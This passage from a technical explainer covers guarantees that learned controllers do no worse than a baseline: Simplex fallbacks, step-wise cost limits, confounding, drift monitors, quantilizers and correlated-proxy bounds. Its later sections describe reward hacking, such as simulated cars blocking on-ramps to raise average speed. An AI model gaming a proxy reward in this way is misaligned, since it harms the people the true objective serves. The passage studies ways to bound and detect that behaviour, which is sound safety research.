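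Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable. This restricts the new controller to conditions the old one can handle. In the cooling plant, a new controller that could safely let the water reach 11°C to save electricity still has to keep it below about 10°C. If the engineer cautiously assumes that the water could warm by 3°C after a handover, the limit falls to 8.6°C, and the old controller takes over more often than necessary.

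The proof also assumes that faults in the new controller cannot corrupt the switch or the trusted controller, that the trusted controller always runs on time, and that the model matches the plant. A failed pump can make the water warm faster, so a region calculated for an intact plant may be too large. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore uses a trusted controller designed to tolerate certain physical faults, and adds a monitor that can also trigger the switch.

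### Safe but worse than before

The Simplex proof does not cover the plant's score. A new controller that runs every chiller at full power all day keeps the water cold, so the switch never intervenes. If the electricity use brings the daily score down to 0.40, the plant is safe but scores 0.30 less than it did under the old controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, described Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another, but that safety does not include the first algorithm's average performance.

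Sha claims that the approach can ensure lower bounds on performance, and illustrates this with sorting. A system runs a fast, unverified sorting program that can only rearrange the items in a list. If the program does not finish in time, or if a check finds the result out of order, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. If the slow program takes 10 seconds and the time limit is 1 second, the whole job takes about 11 seconds at worst. This guarantee depends on being able to start the job again, which is not possible for a cooling plant that a new controller has run badly for an afternoon.

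To include performance, an engineer could treat a running score below some limit as unsafe. The limit has to depend on what the old controller would have scored in the same weather, because a heatwave can bring even the old controller below any useful fixed limit, and then no state would count as recoverable.

### A cost limit at every step

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, define such a limit for a cost that is separate from the reward. In the building, the reward could be the electricity saved and the cost could be discomfort. The learner maximises expected reward, but at every step h of every episode it must satisfy

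cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × baseline's cost so far + hb.

With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, if the old controller would have accumulated a discomfort cost of 20 by noon, the new one may have accumulated at most 22 + 12 × 0.2 = 24.4.

The limit is based on what the baseline would have cost in the same episode, with the same weather and occupants. Garcelon and colleagues rejected a comparison based on rewards actually received because bad luck can lower them. Here, bad luck also raises the baseline's cost, and therefore the limit. Yang and colleagues can thus guarantee with certainty that the limit holds from the first episode, even if the learned policy is terrible. The conservative budget limits only expected losses, and usually with some probability of failure.

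The baseline is not running, so nobody can observe its cost. Yang and colleagues bound it from how far the new controller has departed from the baseline's choices. This requires four kinds of knowledge about the system:

- A change of one unit in the state or action changes the cost of that step by at most L_c, and the next state by at most L_f.
- A change of one unit in the state changes the baseline's action by at most L_π.
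- If the baseline starts from two different states, the gap between them after k steps is at most p(k) times the original gap.
- Every step costs at least ε, which may be zero.

If the new controller departs from the baseline's action by d, the cost of that step changes by at most L_c d and the next state by at most L_f d. If the baseline then took over, the gap in state k steps later would be at most p(k)L_f d, which could change the cost of that step by at most L_c(1 + L_π)L_f p(k)d. Adding these cost bounds over the rest of the episode and dividing by d gives Γ, the most that one unit of departure can add to the difference in cost.

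The algorithm uses Γ to limit each action:

1. It starts with an allowance D equal to λε + b.
2. The learned policy proposes an action. The algorithm replaces it with the closest action for which Γ times the departure from the baseline's action is at most D.
3. After the step, it subtracts the amount used from D and adds another λε + b.
4. It also calculates an allowance from the costs observed so far, and uses that one if it is larger.

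In the cooling plant, let the action be a temperature setpoint, with L_c = 1, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 1 and ε = 1, and suppose the gap halves every hour. Early in the day,

Γ ≈ 1 + (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3.

The first allowance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the new controller can move the setpoint by 0.3/3 = 0.1°C in the first hour. If it copies the old controller instead, the allowance grows to 0.6, which lets it move the setpoint by 0.2°C in the second hour. If the first hour's cost is 5 rather than the minimum of 1, step 4 raises the allowance to 0.8, because the 10% margin applies to a larger cost.

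Without step 4, the proof takes only a few lines. After h steps, the departures have added at most h(λε + b) to the cost. The baseline would have cost at least hε, so the added cost is at most λ times the baseline's cost plus hb.

The limit is much stricter when the effects of an action last. If the concrete stored heat so well that the gap did not shrink during the day, Γ would be 24 in the first hour, and the controller could move the setpoint by only about 0.01°C. In the last hour Γ is always 1, so the controller can make larger changes late in the day. With λ = 0 and b = 0, the controller has to copy the baseline throughout.

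Overestimating the constants keeps the guarantee but permits smaller changes than necessary, while underestimating them can break the guarantee. Real cooling plants may not have such constants, because a chiller that trips at a certain temperature turns a tiny difference in state into a large difference in cooling. The guarantee also covers only the cost, so the new controller can satisfy it and still earn less reward than the old one.

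### How much reward the limit gives up

Yang and colleagues compare their learner with the best policy that has no cost limit. Over K episodes, the regret is at most

K × E[ Σ L_Q × max(0, η − (λε + b + g)/Γ) ]

plus a term that grows with √K. The sum is over the steps of an episode. L_Q measures how strongly the best policy's value depends on its action, η is the largest difference between that policy's action and the baseline's, and g is the extra allowance from observed costs.

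The first term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so learning never removes this loss. If the best setpoint is 2°C from the old one and the controller can move it by only 0.1°C, the bound includes the value lost by stopping 1.9°C short. The second term is the ordinary loss incurred while learning. Its √K growth rate assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. This rate holds with high probability, whereas the cost limit holds with certainty.

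Some permanent loss is inevitable if the best policy breaks the limit. Yang and colleagues call the permanent loss under their method inevitable, but their theorem gives only an upper bound on it. Their method uses a worst-case calculation to determine the permitted actions, so another method might satisfy the same limit and lose less.

The experiments simulated a data centre that can postpone some of its work until more renewable electricity is available. The cost depended on the backlog of unfinished work, and the baseline scheduled as much computing as it could to keep the backlog small. The experiments used 2019 data on renewable generation in California and on demand for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The learners trained for 4,000 episodes based on the first three months of the year, and the tests used the last two.

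The baseline's cost averaged 27.9 per episode and was 35.0 in the worst episode. A learner without a cost limit averaged 2,070 and reached 5,016. Another learner met its limit on expected cost but broke the step-by-step limit in 27.5% of cases with λ = 2 and in 58.6% with λ = 6. Violations rose even though a larger λ loosens the step-by-step limit, because it also loosened the limit on expected cost that this learner was trained to meet.

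The algorithm for limiting actions never broke the step-by-step limit, even when a random policy proposed the actions. A policy trained with the limit in place earned more reward than one trained without it whose actions were corrected afterward. However, λ = 2 allows three times the baseline's cost plus b per step, far more than an owner who wants performance close to the baseline would accept.

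### Forecasts that may be wrong

A learned model can supply forecasts to a conventional controller instead of choosing actions itself. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies how much the controller should rely on those forecasts. The paper assumes that the system is linear, that everything about it except the disturbances is known, and that the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and actions.

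For a simple case, let x be a room's temperature above its target, u the change that the plant makes, and w the heat from weather and people. Each hour, the new temperature is x + u + w and the cost is x² + u². With no forecast, the standard controller chooses u = −0.618x. With forecasts w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on for this hour and the following ones, Li and colleagues' controller chooses

u = −0.618x − 0.618τ( w₀ + 0.382w₁ + 0.382²w₂ + … ),

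where the trust parameter τ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the room is 0.5°C too warm and the forecast is for 1°C of heat this hour and none afterwards.

| Trust parameter | Cooling applied | Next temperature if the heat arrives | Next temperature if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31°C | 1.19°C above target | 0.19°C above target |
| 0.5 | 0.62°C | 0.88°C above target | 0.12°C below target |
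| 1 | 0.93°C | 0.57°C above target | 0.43°C below target |

Li and colleagues measure performance by the competitive ratio, the controller's cost divided by OPT, the lowest cost possible for someone who knew every disturbance in advance. They prove that the ratio is at most

1 + 2H × min{ τ²E/OPT + (1 − τ)²/C, 1/C + τ²W/OPT }.

E measures the forecast errors and W the size of the forecasts, both weighted by their effect on the controller's actions. H and C are constants of the system. The ratio is 1 with perfect forecasts and full trust, and with no trust it is bounded by a constant however bad the forecasts are. Between these extremes, the bound depends on W/OPT, so it can be very high when extreme heat is wrongly forecast for a mild day.

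The right amount of trust depends on the forecast error, which the engineer may not know in advance. One solution is to follow the forecasts until their total error reaches a threshold, then ignore them, much as a Simplex switch stops using a new controller. But the threshold used in the proof is so low that almost any error makes the controller ignore the forecasts. Li and colleagues therefore also propose a self-tuning version, which repeatedly picks the trust parameter that would have worked best so far. If the forecasts are consistently twice as large as the actual disturbances, the parameter settles at about 0.5.

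For the self-tuning version, the part of the bound that depends on forecast error never exceeds 2H/C. Another term grows with the variation in the disturbances and forecasts, so the guarantee is weaker when conditions change abruptly. In simulations of a path-following robot and an electric vehicle charging station, the self-tuning version did nearly as well as the best fixed trust parameter chosen in hindsight.

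These bounds compare the controller's cost with the best cost in hindsight, not with the cost of a baseline policy. Suppose the best cost in hindsight is 100 and the old controller's cost is 120. A new controller with a guaranteed ratio of 1.5 could cost up to 150, which is 25% more than the old one. No controller can cost less than the best in hindsight, so the guarantee implies that the new controller costs at most 1.5 times as much as any baseline. To show that the new controller is no worse than the old one, the engineer would also need to know how far the old controller's cost is above the best in hindsight.

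### Two real buildings with the old controller on standby

In the live cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, the existing controllers served as both the fallback and the standard of comparison. Luo and colleagues report that a set of fixed rules ran each chiller plant by default. The learned controller, BCOOLER, recommended settings every five minutes, but the plant followed them only after an operator flipped a switch. The rules took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. Staff on either side could also turn BCOOLER off manually, and then an operator had to turn it back on.

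At each step, BCOOLER considered up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and the sensor readings, such as water temperatures, that were subject to another 24 limits. The controller discarded any combination that might break a limit, allowing an extra margin where the networks disagreed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement, and 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one instead.

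This resembles Simplex but lacks its proof. BCOOLER could always meet the 59 limits on its own settings, but it was certain to meet the sensor limits only if its predictions were correct. The automatic handover came after a violation, and Luo and colleagues do not describe calculating the states from which the old controller could recover. In one trial, BCOOLER met the sensor limits about as often as the old controller, which also broke them sometimes, partly because some limits were too strict.

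The existing logs were of little use for training, as one would expect from the theory of off-policy evaluation. The fixed rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings as inputs. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. Each day added only about 300 examples, and the building manager expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks. The performance proofs for SPIBB would require far more data than BCOOLER could collect in that time.

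BCOOLER alternated daily with the old rules for three months at each site, and used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trials, so BCOOLER may have faced a stronger baseline than in a typical plant. However, the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, so its midsummer savings could be smaller.

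Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for these savings and no statistical guarantee that BCOOLER would perform at least as well as the old rules. Alternating the controllers for three months gave each one about 45 days. If daily energy use, adjusted for weather and load, had a standard deviation of 10% and the days were independent, a saving of 9% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. With a standard deviation of 20%, the interval would be about 1% to 17%. The savings are probably real unless the daily figures were very noisy or the comparison was biased.

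Heat stored in the concrete may have biased the comparison, because it can last longer than the two hours of data that the analysts discarded after each handover. If BCOOLER saved energy by leaving the building warmer overnight, the old controller would have used more energy the next day, and the comparison would have overstated the savings.

The figures also come from a changing series of policies, because BCOOLER retrained every day and engineers fixed its software during the trials. Its savings increased over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from learning, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the work as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

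## How a valid guarantee lapses after deployment

BCOOLER retrained its policy every day, so a proof about one day's policy would not have covered the next day's. A guarantee can also fail while the policy stays the same, because the building changes or because an assumption behind the proof was never true.

### Many small updates

Slack adds up if each accepted controller becomes the baseline for the next. Twenty updates with a slack of 0.02 each can lower the cooling plant's daily score from 0.70 to 0.30 without breaking any single guarantee. The chance of error also grows with each update, as it does when an engineer tests many candidates. The union bound adds the error chances of the individual tests, so for 20 tests at 5% each it reaches 100% and no longer limits the chance that at least one test is wrong.

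Thomas and colleagues originally claimed that the incremental version of their procedure had at most a 2δ chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. For 20 rounds with δ = 5%, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 100%. The corrected bound may be too pessimistic. If errors were independent across rounds, the bound would be 64%, but Thomas notes that this figure remains unproven for rounds that share training data.

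Medical statisticians call the gradual loss of quality "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for a diagnostic program whose manufacturer keeps proposing new versions. The simulation scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A version could pass the approval test with a loss of up to 0.05 on one measure if it improved the other. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. When the test compared each version only with the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 over 200 rounds, more than the permitted 0.05. It ended at 0.779 when the test compared each version with the original instead.

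If each proposal is compared only with the original, a version can lose later gains and still pass. This lowered the final sensitivity in another simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The original's sensitivity was 0.697. The final sensitivity was 0.749 when proposals were compared with the original and 0.801 when they were compared with the last approved version.

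Feng and colleagues' own method compares each proposal with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window. Each test uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds, the final sensitivity was 0.778 in the first simulation and 0.799 in the second. But over 150 rounds, the same budget allows about two bad approvals.

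An engineer could give test k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so that the total never exceeds δ over any number of rounds. With δ = 5%, the twentieth test gets 0.012% and needs about five times as much data as a test at 5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic approval cannot keep errors under control indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

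An ordinary 95% bound applies to a sample size fixed in advance, so an engineer who recomputes it daily and stops the first time the controller passes has more than a 5% chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% probability. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that such bounds remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. They cover repeated checks of one controller, but testing 20 different controllers still requires dividing the allowed error probability, δ, among them.

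| Remedy | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every update with the original baseline | Total slack | Later gains disappear, and errors still accumulate |
| Divide δ among all tests | Chance of any bad approval | Later tests need much more data |
| Set an error budget for a moving window | Bad approvals within the window | Errors accumulate over longer periods |
| Use a bound valid at all times | Errors from checking one controller repeatedly | Each new controller needs its own share of δ |

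### Conditions that change

The guarantee still holds if a change lowers both controllers' scores equally, but it can fail if the change lowers the new controller's score more. Suppose the new controller's advantage over the old one falls steadily from 0.06 to −0.02 over 100 logged days. The average advantage over the whole log is 0.02, but if the trend continues, the new controller will be 0.04 worse than the old one on day 125.

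Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore define the guarantee for a chosen future episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return in that episode must be no lower than the baseline's. No method can ensure this if the environment may change arbitrarily. Even a limit on the speed of change helps little. If the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of at most ε per episode, and the expected rewards stay the same, performance can still change by up to

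γRε / (1 − γ)²

per episode. With γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.001, this is 0.38, enough to cross the entire range of possible returns in about 105 episodes.

Chandak and colleagues instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, apart from independent noise. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. It reweights past episodes to estimate what each policy would have scored at the time.
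2. It fits a curve to each policy's estimates and extends it to the future episode.
3. It creates artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, and uses them to put limits around each forecast.
4. It adopts the new policy only if the lower limit on its forecast is above the upper limit on the baseline's.

One experiment compared SPIN with a similar test that assumes no change, using a simulated recommender system in which users' interests follow a seasonal cycle. The table shows how often each method broke the guarantee, which permitted a rate of 5%.

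| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The older type of test did worst when change was slow, because its estimates were then precise but wrong. Under fast change, they were so noisy that it rarely approved anything. SPIN exceeded 5% at the higher speeds, which can happen because its forecast limits are exact only with unlimited data and it reuses test data. Because SPIN is more cautious, it gained less over the baseline when nothing changed, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.85 for the older test. Under slow change, it gained more, 0.28 compared with 0.12.

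The smoothness assumption excludes sudden breaks, such as a new chiller or a recalibrated sensor. SPIN also assumes that the controller's own actions do not cause the change, so it would not cover tenants who move out because the building is too warm. An engineer can check how well the curve fits past data, but not whether the trend will continue. The guarantee covers only the forecast episode, so the engineer has to renew it.

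### Reasons that the logs do not contain

Historical data can mislead even if nothing changes. An observational study of hormone replacement therapy suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because heart disease was more common among treated women. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, discuss a common explanation: women who chose the therapy also tended to look after their health in ways the data did not record. Such a hidden factor, which affects both the decision and the outcome, is called a confounder.

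The same can happen in the cooling plant if human operators made the logged decisions. Suppose they lowered the setpoint on 50 days and left it unchanged on another 50. Suppose they also knew from an events calendar when the building would be quiet, but the calendar is not in the logs.

| | Days scoring 0.8 | Days scoring 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 30 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Held | 25 | 25 | 0.70 |

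Lowering the setpoint appears to gain 0.02 over a baseline that always holds it constant. But if operators lowered it more often on quiet days, which tend to score well anyway, the gain may come from the type of day rather than the lower setpoint.

Kallus and Zhou limit the possible influence of hidden reasons with a sensitivity parameter Γ. The odds of the logged action, given everything the operators knew, may differ from the odds given the recorded data by at most a factor of Γ. If W is 1 divided by the action's estimated probability, its true value then lies between

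1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

Here each action has probability 0.5, so W = 2. With Γ = 1.5, the true probability on any day may be between 0.4 and 0.6, and W between 1.67 and 2.5. In the worst case for lowering, its good days get the smaller weight and its bad days the larger one, which reduces its average to

(30 × 1.67 × 0.8 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.6) / (30 × 1.67 + 20 × 2.5) = 0.70.

The opposite weights raise the average for holding to 0.72, so the apparent gain of 0.02 could be a loss of 0.02. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not resolve this. The worst case becomes a loss once Γ exceeds about 1.22. That would happen if a hidden reason moved the operators' probability from 50% to just over 55% on some days and just under 45% on others.

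Kallus and Zhou's method searches for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline. As with the objective of Petrik and colleagues, this gain is never negative in the data. In the example with Γ = 1.5, the method keeps the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy's true performance is no worse than the baseline's, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The proof requires Γ to be large enough and every action to have some minimum probability, even given the hidden information.

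Nobody can estimate Γ from the logs alone. Kallus and Zhou recommend leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change, then judging whether a hidden factor could matter as much. In the hormone data, apart from strong predictors such as age, leaving out a variable multiplied the odds by about 0.8 to 1.2. In the cooling example, the worst case is a gain of 0.002 at Γ = 1.2 and a loss of 0.002 at Γ = 1.25, so the decision would depend on a judgement that no data can confirm.

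They trained policies on 48,458 records from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 participants in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial credit for the therapy's other benefits. When the credit was moderate, methods that ignored hidden factors did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method improved on treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the credit was high and treating most women was best, the robust method's caution made it do worse than an ordinary method.

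The problem grows with the number of decisions. If hidden information can distort each hourly choice by a factor of 1.22, the relative weight of two days with 24 choices each can be wrong by a factor of about 130. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to problems in which decisions continue indefinitely. Logs from an automatic controller don't have this problem if they include everything the controller used, because its action probabilities are then known.

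### Actions and conditions that the logs do not contain

Suppose the old controller always holds the setpoint on very hot days, which make up 20% of the log. It averages 0.72 on other days and 0.62 on hot ones, or 0.70 overall. The new controller acts the same on other days but always lowers the setpoint on hot ones. The log contains no hot day with a lowered setpoint, so every hot day has weight zero.

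Suppose lowering goes badly and the new controller scores only 0.40 on hot days. Its true average is 0.656, below the required 0.68. The result of the test depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Estimate for the new controller |
|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.576 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.72 |
| Correction of a constant prediction of 0.70 | 0.716 |

Ordinary importance sampling counts the hot days as zero, which errs on the safe side. Weighted importance sampling ignores them, and the correction method keeps its prediction of 0.70 for them. The last two estimates would not change even if the new controller scored zero on every hot day, and more data would make the engineer more confident in them. Before running any test, the engineer has to check that the logs contain every action the new controller might take in each kind of situation. Where actions are missing,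 the new controller has to copy the baseline until new logs include them.

A missing state variable is harder to spot. Suppose a late start to the morning's cooling keeps the building comfortable only if the concrete is already cool, but the state description omits the concrete's temperature. Under the old controller, the concrete is cool on 90% of mornings, so 1,000 logged late starts give a precise estimate of 90% comfort. The new controller cools less at night, so the concrete is cool on only half of mornings and late starts work only half the time. A count of 1,000 is far above any threshold used in the SPIBB experiments, but the model behind the proof is wrong because it lacks this variable.

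Reweighting whole episodes can avoid this error, because each logged episode includes the real effect of the night on the morning. But if episodes end at midnight, heat carries over from one episode to the next, and the new controller starts its days in conditions that the logs seldom contain. Longer episodes would include this carryover, but they would also involve more decisions and larger weights.

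### Monitoring after release

An engineer can watch for changes in the inputs, such as outdoor temperature or occupancy, without waiting for the scores. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, compare each new reading with a fixed calibration sample from before release. With 99 calibration readings, a new reading can fall into any of 100 gaps, including the ranges below the lowest reading and above the highest. If nothing has changed, the first new reading has a 1% chance of landing in each gap. If it lands in the top gap, the second has a 2/101 chance of landing there too, because that gap is probably wider than average.

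The test places imaginary bets on these positions at fair odds, starting with a stake of 1. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the winnings ever reach 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the winnings reach 20. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration readings and the test bets as heavily as possible on new readings being high. Each new reading at the 90th percentile then multiplies the winnings by about 1.4, so nine in a row trigger the alarm. The actual algorithm has to learn which way to bet, so it takes longer.

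Kuang and Xia explain that the calibration sample should stay fixed because, if the monitor keeps adding new readings to it, readings from after a change soon make later ones look normal. A monitor that bets only on high or low readings can also miss a change that makes both extremes more common, so they run a second set of bets for that case. In their synthetic tests, the method reached an 80% detection rate earlier than a previous fixed-sample test. They also prove that the size of the calibration sample limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution, so longer monitoring cannot fully replace data from before release.

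These monitors also rely on assumptions. Hot days come in runs, so a week of high readings may be weather and not a lasting change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how such dependence between readings can undermine a monitor, and how a system that adapts itself can make the problem worse. A change that comes late is also hard to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that a common betting method is designed to match the best constant bet over the whole period, which is a poor target when most of the period was normal.

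A change in inputs may do no harm, so other monitors track performance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that computes a lower bound, valid at all times, on a model's average loss since release. If the bound rises above the loss measured before release, the operator has reason to take the model offline and retrain it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that likewise raises an alarm only when performance has fallen too far. Both methods need either outcomes, which may arrive too late in medicine or lending, or good predictions of them.

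A fall in the new controller's score does not show that the old one would have done better. To compare them, the owner can keep running the old controller on randomly chosen days. Suppose it runs on 30 of 300 days and the new one runs on the rest. If daily scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.019. The owner could detect a loss of 0.05 fairly reliably, but not one of 0.02. If the new controller is better by 0.03 a day, using the old one for 30 days lowers the total score by 0.9.

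On these days, the engineer also learns whether the old controller still works. Its sensors need maintenance, its software has to run on the current system, and staff must remember how to hand over control. After a major change, such as a new chiller, the engineer has to remeasure the old controller's performance, because the original 0.70 was measured on the plant before the change.

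## Agents whose true objective cannot be measured

The guarantees so far concern a score that someone can measure. A general AI agent may have an objective that nobody can measure, such as giving good advice or running a company without harming anyone. Its designers train it on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. A proof that the agent's proxy reward is no worse than the baseline's does not establish that the agent does as well on the true objective. The designers can still prove something about the true objective if the agent stays close to the baseline, because people already accept what the baseline does, even if they have never measured how good it is.

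### Sampling from the best of the baseline's actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple method of this kind, called a quantilizer, in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by proxy reward and, rather than taking the best one, draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities.

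With q = 0.01, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as under the baseline, and all others have probability zero. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost(quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) × expected cost(baseline).

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. If the baseline causes some harm once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. Drawing 100 actions from the baseline and taking the one with the highest proxy reward has the same limit, because a harmful action can be taken only if it is among the 100 draws.

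Suppose the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost. The quantilizer is then guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline if its gain in proxy reward is at least 1/q − 1 times the baseline's expected hidden cost. If the old cooling controller's hidden cost averages 0.001 a day, the required daily gain is 0.009 with q = 0.1 and 0.099 with q = 0.01. Optimising harder by lowering q can therefore lose the guarantee. To check that the guarantee holds, the engineer needs to know an upper limit on the baseline's expected hidden cost.

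The bound is of little use for harms that the baseline causes often. Suppose the old controller lets in fresh air on half of all days and the proxy ignores air quality. The baseline then has a 50% chance of stale air, and multiplying that by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which does not limit the probability.

The bound also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Each choice can multiply a probability by 1/q, so T choices can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by (1/q)ᵀ. Suppose a harm requires an unusual choice in each of three successive hours, and the baseline makes each choice with probability 1%, so it causes the harm one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses hour by hour may make all three choices with certainty, which multiplies the probability of harm by a million. Ranking whole three-hour plans would limit the factor to 100, but the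 designer would have to be able to sample and score whole plans.

The multiplication does not occur when a single choice can cause the harm and the baseline makes that choice with probability at most h in every state. The risk is then at most h/q at each step and at most Th/q over T steps.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

The quantilizer's bound assumes nothing about the quality of the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the baseline visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. Preventing reward hacking in this sense means meeting a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee with no slack.

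In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. When these cars drive much like people, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. A policy trained only to maximize average speed makes the cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramps never arrive.

Their guarantee depends on the chi-squared distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits every state and action, discounted over time. For each state and action, the calculation squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by the baseline's frequency, and the distance is the sum of the results. If the baseline spends half its time in each of two situations and the new policy spends 75% of its time in one, the distance is

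0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25.

The distance is infinite if the new policy does anything that the baseline never does. Writing it as χ², and measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline, the theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to a policy at distance χ² from the baseline changes the average of any quantity by at most √(Vχ²), where V is the quantity's variance under the baseline. The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the true gain.

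With r = 0.6 and a distance of 0.25, the subtracted term is √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4, so the theorem guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.4 standard deviations. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √0.25 = 0.5, so the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee here is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Few policies have a proxy gain between 0.4 and 0.5. For example, in a problem with a single decision, a quantilizer that keeps the best 80% of the baseline's actions is exactly 0.25 away from the baseline, but it gains only 0.35 if proxy rewards follow a normal distribution.

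Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound as a training objective, defined as the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the distance. As with the worst-case comparison of Petrik and colleagues, the policy that maximises this objective cannot have a negative bound, but it may be the baseline itself. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy is better than the baseline on both the proxy and true rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound.

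Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the guarantee by finding the worst case among all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

It is tighter because it removes the part of the distance that the proxy gain already explains. In the example, the break-even point is still 0.4, but at a proxy gain of 0.5 the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.17 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the 2024 method across five simulated environments, and more consistent results as the correlation varied.

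### Where the correlation comes from

Both bounds assume r is known, but estimating it requires true rewards for at least some of the baseline's behaviour. Experts might closely study and score 100 independent hours from the logs. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. At the lower end, the required proxy gain rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

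Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose the true reward in ordinary hours has a standard deviation of 1, and one hour in a million brings a loss of 10,000 that is not reflected in the proxy. The disaster lowers the true correlation r from 0.6 to about 0.06, which raises the required proxy gain to 0.499 out of a possible 0.5. A sample of 100 hours would almost certainly contain no disaster, so the measured correlation would still be about 0.6. If experts cannot judge even the baseline's ordinary behaviour, r cannot be estimated and has to be assumed.

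### Five tests of staying close

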